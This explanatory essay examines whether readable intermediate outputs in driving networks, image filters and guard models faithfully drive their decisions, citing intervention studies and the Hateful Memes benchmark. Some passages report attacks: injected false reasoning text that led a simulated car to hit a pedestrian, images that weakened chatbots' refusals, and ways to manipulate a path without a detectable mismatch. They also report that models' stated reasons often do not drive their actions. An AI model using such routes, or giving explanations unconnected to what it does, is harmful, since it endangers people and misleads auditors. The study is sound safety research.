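Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. If a filter blocks half of all pictures, the uncertainty about its decision is 1 bit. If the true answer to "contains text" reduces that uncertainty by 0.30 bits and the predicted score reduces it by 0.45, the leakage is 0.15.

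A low score on this measure doesn't show that the decision uses the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the score for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, the leakiest design 0.108, and a model called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, which therefore carry almost no surplus information. The measure covers what Z contains, so an auditor still has to find out what the decision uses.

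*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether readable concepts drive the decision. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer matched the pictures, and retrained each model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy on a dataset with ten classes. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage. An older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer reads class information from the continuous concept scores.

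Such tests are needed even when the concepts are accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accurate concepts can still leak. It compares two classifiers, one using the true concepts and one using the predicted concepts, starting with the concepts least related to the class. If the predicted concepts lead to better guesses about the class, they carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

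### Perception outputs attached to driving networks

The mapping, tracking and prediction modules in some end-to-end driving networks look like the stages of a classical pipeline, but their outputs don't necessarily feed the planner.

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, tested which links between modules the planner needed in the research system UniAD. UniAD's planner reads learned vectors from the motion module. A further step then adjusts the planned path using predicted occupancy, a readable map of the areas that other road users are expected to fill. A different map can produce a different path, so to that extent the map faithfully shows what drives the decision. But removing the adjustment improved the plans. The average collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16%, and the average distance from the path a human had driven fell from 0.83 to 0.74 metres. UniAD had been trained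 without the adjustment, which tended to produce zigzag paths near groups of objects.

PARA-Drive, the network they built next, removes the remaining links. Its planner takes as input only a learned grid of features of the surroundings seen from above and data about the car itself, such as its past positions and the navigation command. The mapping, motion and occupancy modules use the same grid but pass nothing to the planner. Engineers can therefore switch off all three while the car is driving without changing the plan. In the notation above, the decision is f(H), and Z is computed from H in a separate branch.

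Intervening on Z therefore has no effect. If someone deleted a pedestrian from PARA-Drive's readable output, the car would follow the same path. So an auditor cannot tell whether the planner took a pedestrian into account by checking whether she appears in that output.

The modules still matter during training. When Weng and colleagues trained a version without the occupancy task, the average collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%. Leaving out motion prediction raised it to 0.60%. Leaving out mapping didn't increase collisions, but the share of planned points in the wrong lane rose from 1.2% to 3.0%. Learning these tasks evidently shapes the shared features in ways that help the planner. PARA-Drive's readable outputs are thus some evidence of what its hidden features contain. If the map module can draw a lane boundary from the grid, information about that boundary is available to the planner,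 whether or not the planner uses it.

These results come from recorded drives, in which the network's plans could not affect what happened next. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) claims that engineers can also remove selected modules from such networks and preserve driving performance in simulations where the plans do affect what happens next. So the presence of a perception module in a diagram is poor evidence that the car needs it to decide. To find out, someone has to trace the module's connections or test the network without it.

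### Waymo's mixed interface

Waymo's system passes both structured objects and learned embeddings between its modules, so it is a case of f(Z, H). Waymo describes the embeddings as the "rich interface" between components. It says the objects and other structured outputs are used to check safety in the car, run simulations efficiently, and give feedback to the Critic.

Waymo uses embeddings because it doubts that a readable list could be enough. Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can simply "enumerate a set of variables" sufficient for good driving. The article's author suspects that Waymo uses a learned vector for each object, which for a pedestrian might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. An object list could then contain "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" while the vector also encoded that she had turned her head away. If the car slowed down because she was looking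 away, the list would be accurate but omit the reason.

The vision-language model provides another possible side channel. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are physically clear, and the model can prompt the car to turn around. An auditor with only the objects and their positions would see an open road and an unexplained U-turn. The auditor might be able to explain the turn from the model's signal, if that signal is readable and Waymo stores it.

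According to Understanding AI, Waymo's engineers can test the sensor fusion encoder by itself, by comparing its output with the objects known to be in a scene. This shows whether the object list is accurate. To find out whether the list is also faithful, meaning that it drives the planned path, they would have to delete a pedestrian from the list, leave the embeddings untouched and see whether the path changed. Waymo's public description contains no results from such a test.

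Readable intermediate outputs may also drive one decision more than another in the same car. The path could depend mainly on the embeddings, while the validation layer that accepts or rejects the path depends on the objects. The object list would then explain a rejection much better than it would explain the path.

### Written reasons in driving models

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce text as well as a planned path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, for example, write a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" and then plan the movement. The sentence is another intermediate output, so the same test is needed to tell whether it drives the movement.

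Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a path decoder that receives the model's internal record of the images, the car's past motion and the written reasoning. The text can influence the path, but the decoder can also bypass it and use the images. In other models, such as OneVL, the text can't influence the path. OneVL plans from hidden reasoning vectors, and a separate decoder turns those vectors into text that, like PARA-Drive's map, the planner doesn't use. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) notes that corrupting this text would therefore not affect OneVL's actions.

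Nvidia tried to make a model's text and path match through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs. For each example, a set of rules checked whether the path matched the behaviour described in the text. In a small version of the model, the consistency score started at 0.62. Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning raised the text's grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered consistency to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85. Foutter and colleagues argue that text can match the path and still not be faithful.

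Two teams have since run intervention tests. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text produced by three models in a driving simulator and left their other inputs alone. To check the method, the team also put each model's own text back in, which changed nothing. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on scenes from real drives. This team reversed the stated decision, negated it or replaced it with one from another scene, then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

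In the table below, the figures for ORION come from Nguyen and colleagues and the rest from Manalu and colleagues.

| Model | Does the text match the planned path? | Does the path follow edited text? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Mostly: 74–100% agreement about speed | No: scrambled words have the same effect |
| AutoVLA | Mostly: stated direction matches in 187 of 202 scenes | Weakly: removing the text matters more than changing its meaning |
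| Alpamayo-R1 | About half the time: 59 of 121 scenes | Clearly for one of three types of edit |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | About half the time: 71 of 155 scenes | Partly: edits have 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras |

In the models whose text best matches their driving, the driving depends least on what the text means. ORION is the clearest case. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, but scrambling the words had nearly the same effect, in 81.4% of steps. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the distance in 90.4% of steps, and by almost twice as much. The shortening is therefore not evidence that the model understood an instruction to brake. ORION's text and path agree because both respond to the same images, much like the caption and image score in the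 filter.

Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, responded to inserted text on an empty simulated road. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 14.9 metres behind its normal position when the text described a pedestrian, and 20.1 metres behind when it described another car. The researchers also placed simulated obstacles on the road and inserted a message that the road was clear. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the car crashed in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the false text. With a stopped car filling the lane, the text had no effect.

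Those figures probably overstate the text's influence in ordinary driving. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real footage, so the simulator's unfamiliar look may have weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect using footage from real drives. Reversing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, whereas blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres. The two results are consistent if the text has more influence when the images are less decisive, as the caption does in the filter when H is near the threshold.

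Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning text entirely from the decoder's input and tested the models on a thousand unusual driving scenarios, such as road closures and accidents. Without the reasoning, driving quality on their 0-to-10 scale rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for the newer Alpamayo 2. They conclude that actions depend only weakly on the reasoning. The quality scores alone are not quite enough to show this, because a model could choose different paths without its text and drive equally well on average. The intervention tests are better evidence because they measure the change in the path directly.

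### Measuring whether text and action match

Estimates of how often Alpamayo's text matches its driving vary widely. For Alpamayo 1.5, *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) found a match in 74% of cases, while Wagner and colleagues found full agreement in 16% of scenarios. Wagner and colleagues found full agreement in 14% of scenarios for Alpamayo 2, and the ten models they tested ranged from 3% to 50%. OneVL reached 39%, although its written text has no connection to its actions.

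Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Wagner and colleagues required every steering and acceleration action in the text to appear in the path. Yu and colleagues had people judge whether the path matched the stated manoeuvre, but only for the 100 of 150 texts that described the scene correctly and proposed something safe and coherent.

The figure of 71 scenes out of 155 has a different weakness. Manalu and colleagues counted a path as leftward or rightward according to where it ended relative to the car. This works well for turns at junctions, but a car that nudges left within a lane that bends right may still end up on the right. Yu and colleagues designed their automatic check to address this problem by measuring the path against the lane as well as in raw coordinates. All four language models they used as judges spotted mismatches better with the lane information.

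Differences in timing can also be counted as disagreements between a model's text and its driving. In the simulator, the Alpamayo models often braked early and were already crawling while still generating instructions to slow down. Nguyen and colleagues' measure counted many of these moments as disagreements, though a passenger would hardly notice anything odd. An auditor should therefore be wary of any single consistency percentage and check what the test counted as a mismatch.

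### Rationales from guard models

When a guard model explains its verdicts, as GuardReasoner-VL does, the verdict can depend on the rationale only if the model generates the rationale first. Even then, the model still has access to the image and the user's text, so the decision is again f(Z, H).

Auditors can easily apply the test used on driving models to guard models. Suppose a guard model blocks the school gate photograph and writes that "See you all on Monday" is a threat. An auditor can replace that rationale with one describing a teacher's welcome, keep the photograph the same, and let the model complete its verdict. If the model still blocks the photograph, the original rationale did not determine the verdict. A paraphrase of the original rationale would serve as the control.

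The driving results are not a good estimate of how guard models would do, because a guard model's verdict is itself a word or a category, which may be easier to derive from text than a path measured in metres. But the weak match between text and action also appears in models that weren't built for driving. When Wagner and colleagues gave the same scenarios to three general-purpose models, full agreement ranged from 30% to 39%. A guard model's accuracy doesn't show whether its stated reason drives its verdict either, since it can reach the right verdict and give a reason that played no part.

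### What an imperfectly faithful output can still tell an auditor

Defenders of readable outputs can reply that an auditor can use an explanation even if it only partly drives the decision. The best evidence for this comes from Yu and colleagues. Among the 100 usable texts from Alpamayo 1.5, 26 did not match the planned path, and 7 of those 26 paths were unsafe. Of the 74 paths that matched their text, only 2 were unsafe. A mismatch is therefore a reasonable basis for examining a drive more closely, even if nobody knows whether the text influenced the path. Checking for mismatches is not enough to ensure safety, because it misses unsafe paths that match their text, and the automatic version raises many false alarms.

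Such outputs are most useful for establishing what the system registered. Manalu and colleagues tested three models by erasing the object that each model had named as important from the camera images. They did this in between 104 and 164 cases per model, and the new text consistently stopped mentioning the object. The text therefore responds to the scene, even where the path responds only weakly to the text. The text can still be wrong. Of the 50 texts that Yu and colleagues rejected, 43 included a claim that the scene didn't support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. An auditor should check each mention against the footage, and should not treat an omission as proof that the system missed something.

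Readable outputs are less useful for finding the part that failed. Wagner and colleagues argue that the text deserves more trust than it usually gets, because when text and action disagreed, the action in the text was usually better. For AutoVLA, the text's action was better in 86% of the disagreements where one was better than the other. Carrying out the stated actions with a simple model of the car's motion improved the driving of eight models out of ten, which suggests that the fault in those models often lies in turning a sound plan into a path. For Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, however, the text's action was better in only 46% and 38% of such disagreements, and following it made the driving worse. A mismatch may therefore help locate the fault, but someone has to judge both the text and the path before blaming either. Only an output that passes the intervention test can explain why the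 car took a particular path.

A better explanation also doesn't show that a developer has fixed a fault. In Nvidia's experiment, the grade for reasoning rose while the match between the reasoning and the driving got worse. By contrast, Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples and found that the planned path often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. An auditor therefore has to test the driving again after an update, regardless of how the reasoning text has changed.

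How useful the text is for detecting deliberate manipulation depends on how the attack works. An attacker who changes the path but not the text may leave a detectable mismatch between them. Planting a false statement in the text of a model like Alpamayo 1.5 may change both, and the example of the pedestrian at the kerb shows that an error in a faithful explanation can also affect the driving.

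## What is lost when one stage reports to the next

The decision of a filter that receives only an image's caption depends entirely on that caption, so the filter can't use anything the caption leaves out. If the captioner omits the balloons on a school gate, no improvement to the filter will recover that detail.

Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct verdict, X the upload and Z a caption computed from X alone. Then

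I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, as in the leakage score above. The caption contains at most as much information about the correct verdict as the upload does, and each later stage can only preserve that amount or reduce it. A classifier can add general knowledge, for example that schools often put up balloons to welcome pupils, and make a guess. It can't find out whether this picture had any.

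The data processing inequality limits how much information about the input a stage receives, but not how well the stage uses it. A weak model may do better with a good caption than with the picture, because the captioner has already extracted some of what the model needs. The inequality also applies inside an end-to-end model, since each layer works only from the previous layer's output and can discard something the decision needs. But end-to-end training favours information that reduces error in the verdict, whereas a separately trained captioner learns to favour what people tend to mention when they describe pictures.

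### Four uploads and a missing word

The loss is greatest when the verdict depends on a combination of inputs. For example, a platform that blocks insults might receive four uploads, each pairing a photograph with a sentence.

| Photograph | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "You smell like this" | Block |
| Roses | "You smell like this" | Allow |
| Skunk | "You smell nothing like this" | Allow |
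| Roses | "You smell nothing like this" | Block |

Anyone who sees both the photograph and the sentence can get all four uploads right. If the captioner copies each sentence correctly but describes every photograph as "a picture taken in a garden", the text classifier receives only two different captions, each shared by one upload it should block and one it should allow. Any verdict it gives a caption is right for one upload and wrong for the other, so its accuracy is 50%. The captions have lost the 1 bit of information that the uploads contain about the correct verdict. A larger classifier or more training examples would not help, but adding the word "skunk" or "roses" to each caption would raise accuracy to 100%.

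Every caption in this example is accurate. An auditor who checked the captions for false statements would find none.

With other rules, the loss is harder to see in the accuracy. If only the skunk with "You smell like this" counted as an insult, the classifier could reach 75% by allowing everything, but it would miss the only insult. On a real platform, where most uploads are harmless, a filter could score far higher and still miss every insult of this kind.

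### The Hateful Memes benchmark

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that researchers at Facebook built around such combinations of picture and text. It gives the example of "love the way you smell today", a sentence that is harmless alone but mean beside a picture of a skunk. The dataset has 10,000 memes. For each hateful one, annotators tried to make a "benign confounder", a harmless near-copy that changes the picture or the sentence only as much as necessary. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a pair of memes built on the word "blast". The word is innocent beside friends dancing at a party, but beside a man in traditional dress it suggests an explosion and turns the meme into a racist stereotype.

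The annotators started from more than a million images posted in public groups. They removed memes with slurs, which a text filter alone could catch, and rebuilt others with licensed stock photographs. Each finished meme took an average of 27 minutes. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and sentence are combined, and 10% are hateful through the picture or the sentence alone. The harmless half consists of near-copies with a new picture (20%), near-copies with a new sentence (20%) and unrelated memes (10%). Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time.

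| What the judge used | Test accuracy in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52–53% |
| Sentence only | 62.8% |
| Both, with two separate scores averaged | 63.2% |
| Both, processed jointly (best model) | 69.5% |
| Both, judged by trained people | 84.7% |

Classifying memes by the sentence alone works better than guessing, partly because some memes are hateful in their wording. Averaging the sentence score with a picture score barely improves on that, and the four uploads above show why. The two that the platform should block contain, between them, one skunk, one bunch of roses and one of each sentence, and so do the two it should allow. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, whatever scores the photographs and sentences receive, so no threshold can block both insults and allow both compliments. A platform that adds up the results of separate image and text filters has the same weakness.

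Joint models have since come close to the human figure. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% on the 1,000-meme test set for ProKDA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task. The last few points may be hard to gain or interpret, because the original annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful.

ProKDA's mistakes show that a joint model can also miss the decisive attribute. In one meme, the words "vegetable soup" appear with a kitchen scene of people with intellectual disabilities. According to Xu and colleagues, the model missed the insult because it did not identify the disability. A caption reading "two people cooking" would reveal that omission, but a bare "no" when asked whether the meme is hateful does not.

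### Turning the picture into text

Early caption-based detectors used ordinary captioning models, whose captions often omit the characteristics that hateful memes attack. *Pro-Cap* (Cao, Hee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meme that attacks Muslims by claiming that the girl in the picture is the man's wife. The caption described a father hugging his daughter and did not mention religion, and the text classifier judged the meme harmless.

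Pro-Cap replaces the caption with answers to a fixed list of questions. A vision-language model describes the picture in general, then answers questions about race, gender, religion, nationality, disability and animals. The system uses the answers about people only if the model confirms that the picture contains a person. The classifier receives these answers and the meme's text.

Accuracy on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes development set was 67.8% with ordinary captions, 70.1% with only Pro-Cap's general question, and 72.3% with all of Pro-Cap's questions. So about half the gain came from using a better model to describe the picture and half from asking about likely targets. The targeted questions added only 0.3 points on a set of memes that all concerned women. Cao and colleagues think the general descriptions already covered gender in those memes.

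Asking more questions also gives the model more chances to produce false details. For one hateful meme, the model described the same picture as a black cat on a tiled floor and as a man with a clock on his head. Another answer included the fact that the person was Muslim, and the filter classified the meme correctly. An auditor of such a system can read everything the classifier received and see that much of it was false, even when the verdict was right.

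*Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025) reports that evidence is also lost when developers train vision-language models to avoid biased remarks. Many of these models write "a person" in captions where the judging stage needs to know the person's race or disability. The paper's system, U-CoT+, asks a small vision model about one attribute at a time. A text model then combines the answers into a description and judges it step by step against written guidelines.

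U-CoT+ reached 72.5% and 72.9% on Hateful Memes with two text models as judges. The small vision models scored 60.4% and 64.2% when they judged the memes directly. The vision models had the information but did not make use of it, so the result is consistent with the data processing inequality. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of captioning, since the text models were larger. With text models of about the same size as the vision models and no guidelines, accuracy was 63.5% and 66.7%, so captioning alone did not help much.

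A direct model trained on labelled memes reached 82.1% in the same comparison. U-CoT+ had no such training, so the ten-point gap does not measure how much was lost in captioning. When Pan and colleagues used descriptions from GPT-4o mini, a stronger vision model, accuracy rose slightly with one judge and fell with the other. They conclude that vision was not the main bottleneck. It did cause some errors, though. In one meme, the captioner did not identify Anne Frank, so the judge lacked the context needed to classify a joke involving ash as offensive.

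Captions can also be used to keep a picture away from a chatbot. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes ECSO, a method in which the chatbot first answers with the picture in view and then judges whether its own answer is harmful. It writes a caption only if it finds harm, and then answers again from the caption alone. The harm check therefore does not rely on the caption.

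Losing information is part of ECSO's purpose. The researchers gave five models 1,110 harmful requests, each with a harmless picture. Most of the models gave a harmless reply only about 20% of the time with the picture attached, but nearly always without it. They had learned to refuse harmful text, and adding a picture interfered with that training. The researchers also tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is mostly in the picture. It raised one model's average share of harmless replies across eight categories from 48.8% to 86.4%.

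The check wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of ordinary questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. A flagged question gets a second answer instead of a refusal, but that answer is worse if the caption omits details the question depends on. For the model ShareGPT4V, the check flagged 4.2% of the questions in MMBench, a general benchmark. Accuracy across the whole benchmark fell from 66.5% to 66.1% when the captioner saw the user's question, and to 65.8% when it did not. Since only the flagged questions got a second answer, these drops imply losses of roughly 9 and 17 points on those questions. One question depended on the positions of two elephants, which the caption included only when the captioner saw the question.

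### Judging the picture directly

A direct guard model receives the picture itself. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model of the same name that also receives a written policy and returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category and a rationale. On 824 test images, its larger version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on safe images) of 90.8%. It caught 91.4% of the unsafe images, and together these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 Vision missed more than 99% of the unsafe images in the same test, though Meta built it to screen conversations with chatbots.

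The test favours LlavaGuard because its training and test images come from the same collection and follow the same policy categories. It also uses images without accompanying text, so a high score doesn't show that the model can handle a harmless picture combined with a harmless sentence.

LlavaGuard gives a rationale with its rating, but the rationale comes last, so the rating can't depend on it. The written policy is more useful for testing, because an auditor can edit it to allow the violated category and see whether the rating changes from unsafe to safe. Helff and colleagues' published scores imply that LlavaGuard handled about 89% of such cases correctly. Other guard models give auditors less information. Meta's Llama Guard 4 returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated, and Google's ShieldGemma 2 gives a yes or no for each policy.

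ProKDA outputs "yes" or "no" to whether a meme is hateful, and gives an explanation only in response to a separate prompt. Its developers separated the two because the same 7-billion-parameter base model scored lower on Hateful Memes when trained to explain first and then decide (72.0%) than when trained only to decide (75.6%). Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between the two training goals. The model still has the picture when it decides, so the drop doesn't come from information lost between stages.

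Better training can remove that loss. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) first taught a model the detailed categories of a moderation policy, then rewarded it for explanations that led to confident, correct verdicts. The model scored 81.1 on Hateful Memes by macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, while the best earlier direct system scored 80.1. ProKDA has since reached 83.4 on the same measure.

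The table lists the systems side by side, but their tests differ too much to rank them. A dash marks a system whose headline figures don't separate false alarms from misses.

| System | What the judge receives | Test | Result | False alarms | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Cap | Meme text and answers about the picture | 500 memes | 72.3% accuracy | – | Every answer |
| U-CoT+ | Description and guidelines | Hateful Memes test set | 72.5–72.9% accuracy | – | Description, guidelines, written reasoning |
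| ECSO | Picture for the check, caption for the second answer | MM-SafetyBench, eight categories | 86.4% harmless replies | 0–4.6% of ordinary questions | Both answers, the check, the caption |
| LlavaGuard | Picture and policy | 824 images | 90.8% balanced accuracy | About 10% of safe images | Rating, category, later rationale |
| ProKDA | Whole meme | Hateful Memes test set | 83.5% accuracy | – | Yes or no; explanation on request |

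A model that reads only a description of a picture can judge it better than one that sees the picture. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading general-purpose models from April 2026 on HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 78.8% on 354 memes. U-CoT+ had scored 83.9% on HarMeme with much smaller models that judged only a description. Its text model scored 65.5% without the written guidelines, so much of U-CoT+'s advantage may come from a clear statement of what counts as harmful, which a direct model could also be given. A direct model trained on labelled examples did better than both, at 88.1%.

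### The same dispute about cars

In a classical driving pipeline, the list of objects serves the same purpose as the caption. Tesla's Elluswamy argues that no such list can work well because there is no clear boundary between perception and planning. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his example of judging whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put. If the perception module lists only each animal's position, the planner must infer its intention without information about its posture, which may show what the animal intends.

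Another of his examples is whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Engineers could add puddles to the list, but the planner might also need to know how deep the puddle is and whether someone is standing beside it. Each addition helps with the cases its designers had in mind. Nebot and Berrio Perez make the same point about training, arguing that a network trained as a whole can find intermediate representations suited to driving rather than to a subtask such as drawing boxes around vehicles.

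According to Understanding AI, Elluswamy also said that Tesla used to favour a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but found human values very difficult to codify. That difficulty is a reason to learn the planner from data instead of writing rules. It isn't a reason to remove the readable list of objects, since a learned planner can take one as its input. Only the argument about the boundary supports removing the list.

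Waymo's Dolgov also holds that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving, so Waymo passes learned vectors along with its objects. An older system might record a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, and discard everything else. But Dolgov calls a monolithic model "wildly inadequate" for reaching full autonomy safely and at scale.

Both men are defending their own company's product, and neither has published a count of the driving errors that object lists cause. The Tempe crash is one clear case, because the prediction stage lost the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed.

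### Why separate stages might need fewer examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, make a theoretical case for stages in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They argue that a system divided into modules that each have a clear meaning, such as detecting vehicles, can need exponentially fewer examples than an end-to-end system.

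It is hard to confirm that a system rarely fails. If it fails once in a billion situations, testers need about a billion examples to see one failure. With far fewer, they can't distinguish it from a system that fails twice as often. When testers can check only the system as a whole, the number of examples they need grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the target failure rate. Training such a system probably takes several orders of magnitude more examples than testing it.

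Modules can reduce this number when an accident requires several things to go wrong together. For example, the camera module may have to miss a vehicle, the radar module may have to miss it too, and the vehicle may have to be in a dangerous position. If T such events have probabilities p₁ to p_T and are nearly independent, then

P(all T events happen) ≤ c^T × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The number c limits how much the earlier events can raise the probability of a later one, and c = 1 if they don't raise it at all. If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 23 million examples in which none of the three events occurred would establish this bound with 99% confidence. Confirming the same rate by testing the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ examples.

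The probabilities multiply only because each module backs up another. In a chain where every stage has to work, errors add up. If a captioner and a classifier each make a mistake on 1% of uploads, and either mistake makes the verdict wrong, the filter is wrong on about 2%.

The argument also depends on c being small. Two modules may share a weakness, for instance if neither saw an overturned lorry in training. If the radar module misses one in a hundred of the vehicles that the camera module misses, rather than one in a million, the chance that both miss a vehicle is 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹². To measure how often the radar module misses these vehicles, testers would need many camera failures. At one failure per million examples, collecting a hundred would take about 100 million examples. Testers who assume near independence are therefore doing so in place of collecting much of the data they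 would need to check it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that a module is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere. This is plausible for vehicles, because those in front of the car are close, and rare types of vehicle more often stand at the roadside. It would have been a poor assumption for pedestrians in Uber's system, which was not designed for jaywalkers.

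For the system as a whole, they derive the bound

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(system fails although every module works)

provided that all the modules work together at least half the time. They take the last term to be close to zero and give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes. But this term also includes every failure due to something the modules were never asked to report. If the object list has no entry for which way a pedestrian is looking, each module can do its job perfectly and the car can still misjudge what she will do. Elluswamy and Dolgov in effect claim that this term is large. The 2016 argument shows how testers could cheaply limit failures inside modules, but it assumes that little of importance is lost between them.

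More recent theory supports part of the case for intermediate steps, though in a simpler setting where a model reaches its answer by applying one learned rule T times. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rules, the number of training examples needed does not depend on T if the examples show every step. If they show only the starting point and the final answer, the number can grow in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that learning from final answers alone can also take an impractical amount of computation, even when the single step is easy to learn.

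Learning only the final answer can also be easier than learning each step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a set of rules that are hard to learn step by step but all give the same final answer, so a learner that needs only the answer requires no examples. A filter that blocks every picture of a weapon is a milder case, because it doesn't need to learn to name each type of weapon.

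### How much to pass on

A narrower interface between stages is easier to read but discards more information. Ten yes-or-no answers are quick to check, but they can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of picture, and the next stage has to treat all pictures with the same answers alike. A paragraph of description can distinguish many more but takes longer to verify. An auditor can't read a learned vector, although it can preserve most of what matters in the picture.

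Richer captions and question-answering stages reduce the loss most when the policy lists the relevant attributes in advance. A hate speech policy lists protected characteristics, so designers know to include questions about religion and disability. Questions also work better when they are tailored to the rest of the upload. For the skunk and the roses, a captioner given the sentence could report which things in the picture have a smell, which a general description might omit.

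They help less when the general description already contains the deciding attribute, or when the judge can't use the answer. They don't help with harms nobody anticipated. Pan and colleagues found that guidelines written mainly for memes about LGBTQ+ people led their system to miss an attack on vegans.

Designers can avoid the loss by passing on the picture along with the caption, but that reopens the side channel, so the caption may no longer explain the verdict. If they pass on only the caption, they can look directly for what it leaves out by testing near-copies like those in Hateful Memes. When two uploads need different verdicts but produce the same caption, a later stage that sees only the caption cannot get both right.

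## Finding the faulty stage in a pipeline

When the upload filter blocks the school gate photograph, an auditor can object both to the caption, which omits the balloons, and to the classifier's category, so they can't tell from the trace alone which stage to blame. A pipeline lets people track an error to its source only if the error has one source and they have a rule for recognising it.

### Three rules for assigning blame

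The first-error rule assigns fault to the earliest stage whose output was wrong. Here that is the captioner, if leaving out the balloons counts as an error. The rule is easy to apply because an auditor only has to read the trace. But it doesn't take into account whether the error mattered, so the captioner is at fault even if mentioning the balloons would not have changed the classifier's output.

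Under the repair rule, a stage is at fault if correcting its output would correct the final decision. To test a stage, the auditor replaces its output with a correct one and reruns the later stages. This resembles the intervention test for faithfulness, except that the substituted value must be correct, not just different. "Correct" must mean what a well-functioning stage would have produced from the input it actually received. Otherwise the last stage would always be at fault, because overwriting its output with the right decision always corrects the result.

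The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, gives each stage a share of the blame. The auditor repairs the stages one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each repair adds when its turn comes. A stage's share is its average over all the orders. Let v be 1 if a set of repairs produces the right decision and 0 if it doesn't. With two stages, the captioner's share is

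½ [v(captioner) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(classifier)]

The first half covers the order in which the captioner comes first, and the second half covers the order in which it comes second.

This average doesn't distinguish between two versions of the filter. In the first, repairing either the caption or the classifier is enough to let the photograph through. The existing classifier would recognise the sentence as a welcome if the caption mentioned the balloons, and a better classifier would classify it as harmless even without that detail. In the second, both need repair, because the existing classifier ignores decorations and even a good classifier would reasonably treat the sentence as suspicious if the caption left out the balloons.

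| Repairs made | Decision if either repair is enough | Decision if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Captioner only | Right | Wrong |
| Classifier only | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Right | Right |
| Shapley share of each stage | ½ | ½ |

If either repair alone is enough, the captioner's share is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If both are necessary, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. By symmetry, the classifier's share is also ½ in both cases.

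The two cases need different remedies. If either repair is enough, the developer can improve whichever stage is easier to improve. If both are necessary, improving one stage won't correct the result for this photograph, and a developer who tries it may wrongly conclude that the stage was working properly. The repair rule separates the two cases, but awkwardly, because both stages are at fault in the first case and neither is in the second. The first-error rule doesn't separate them, because the captioner is at fault in both.

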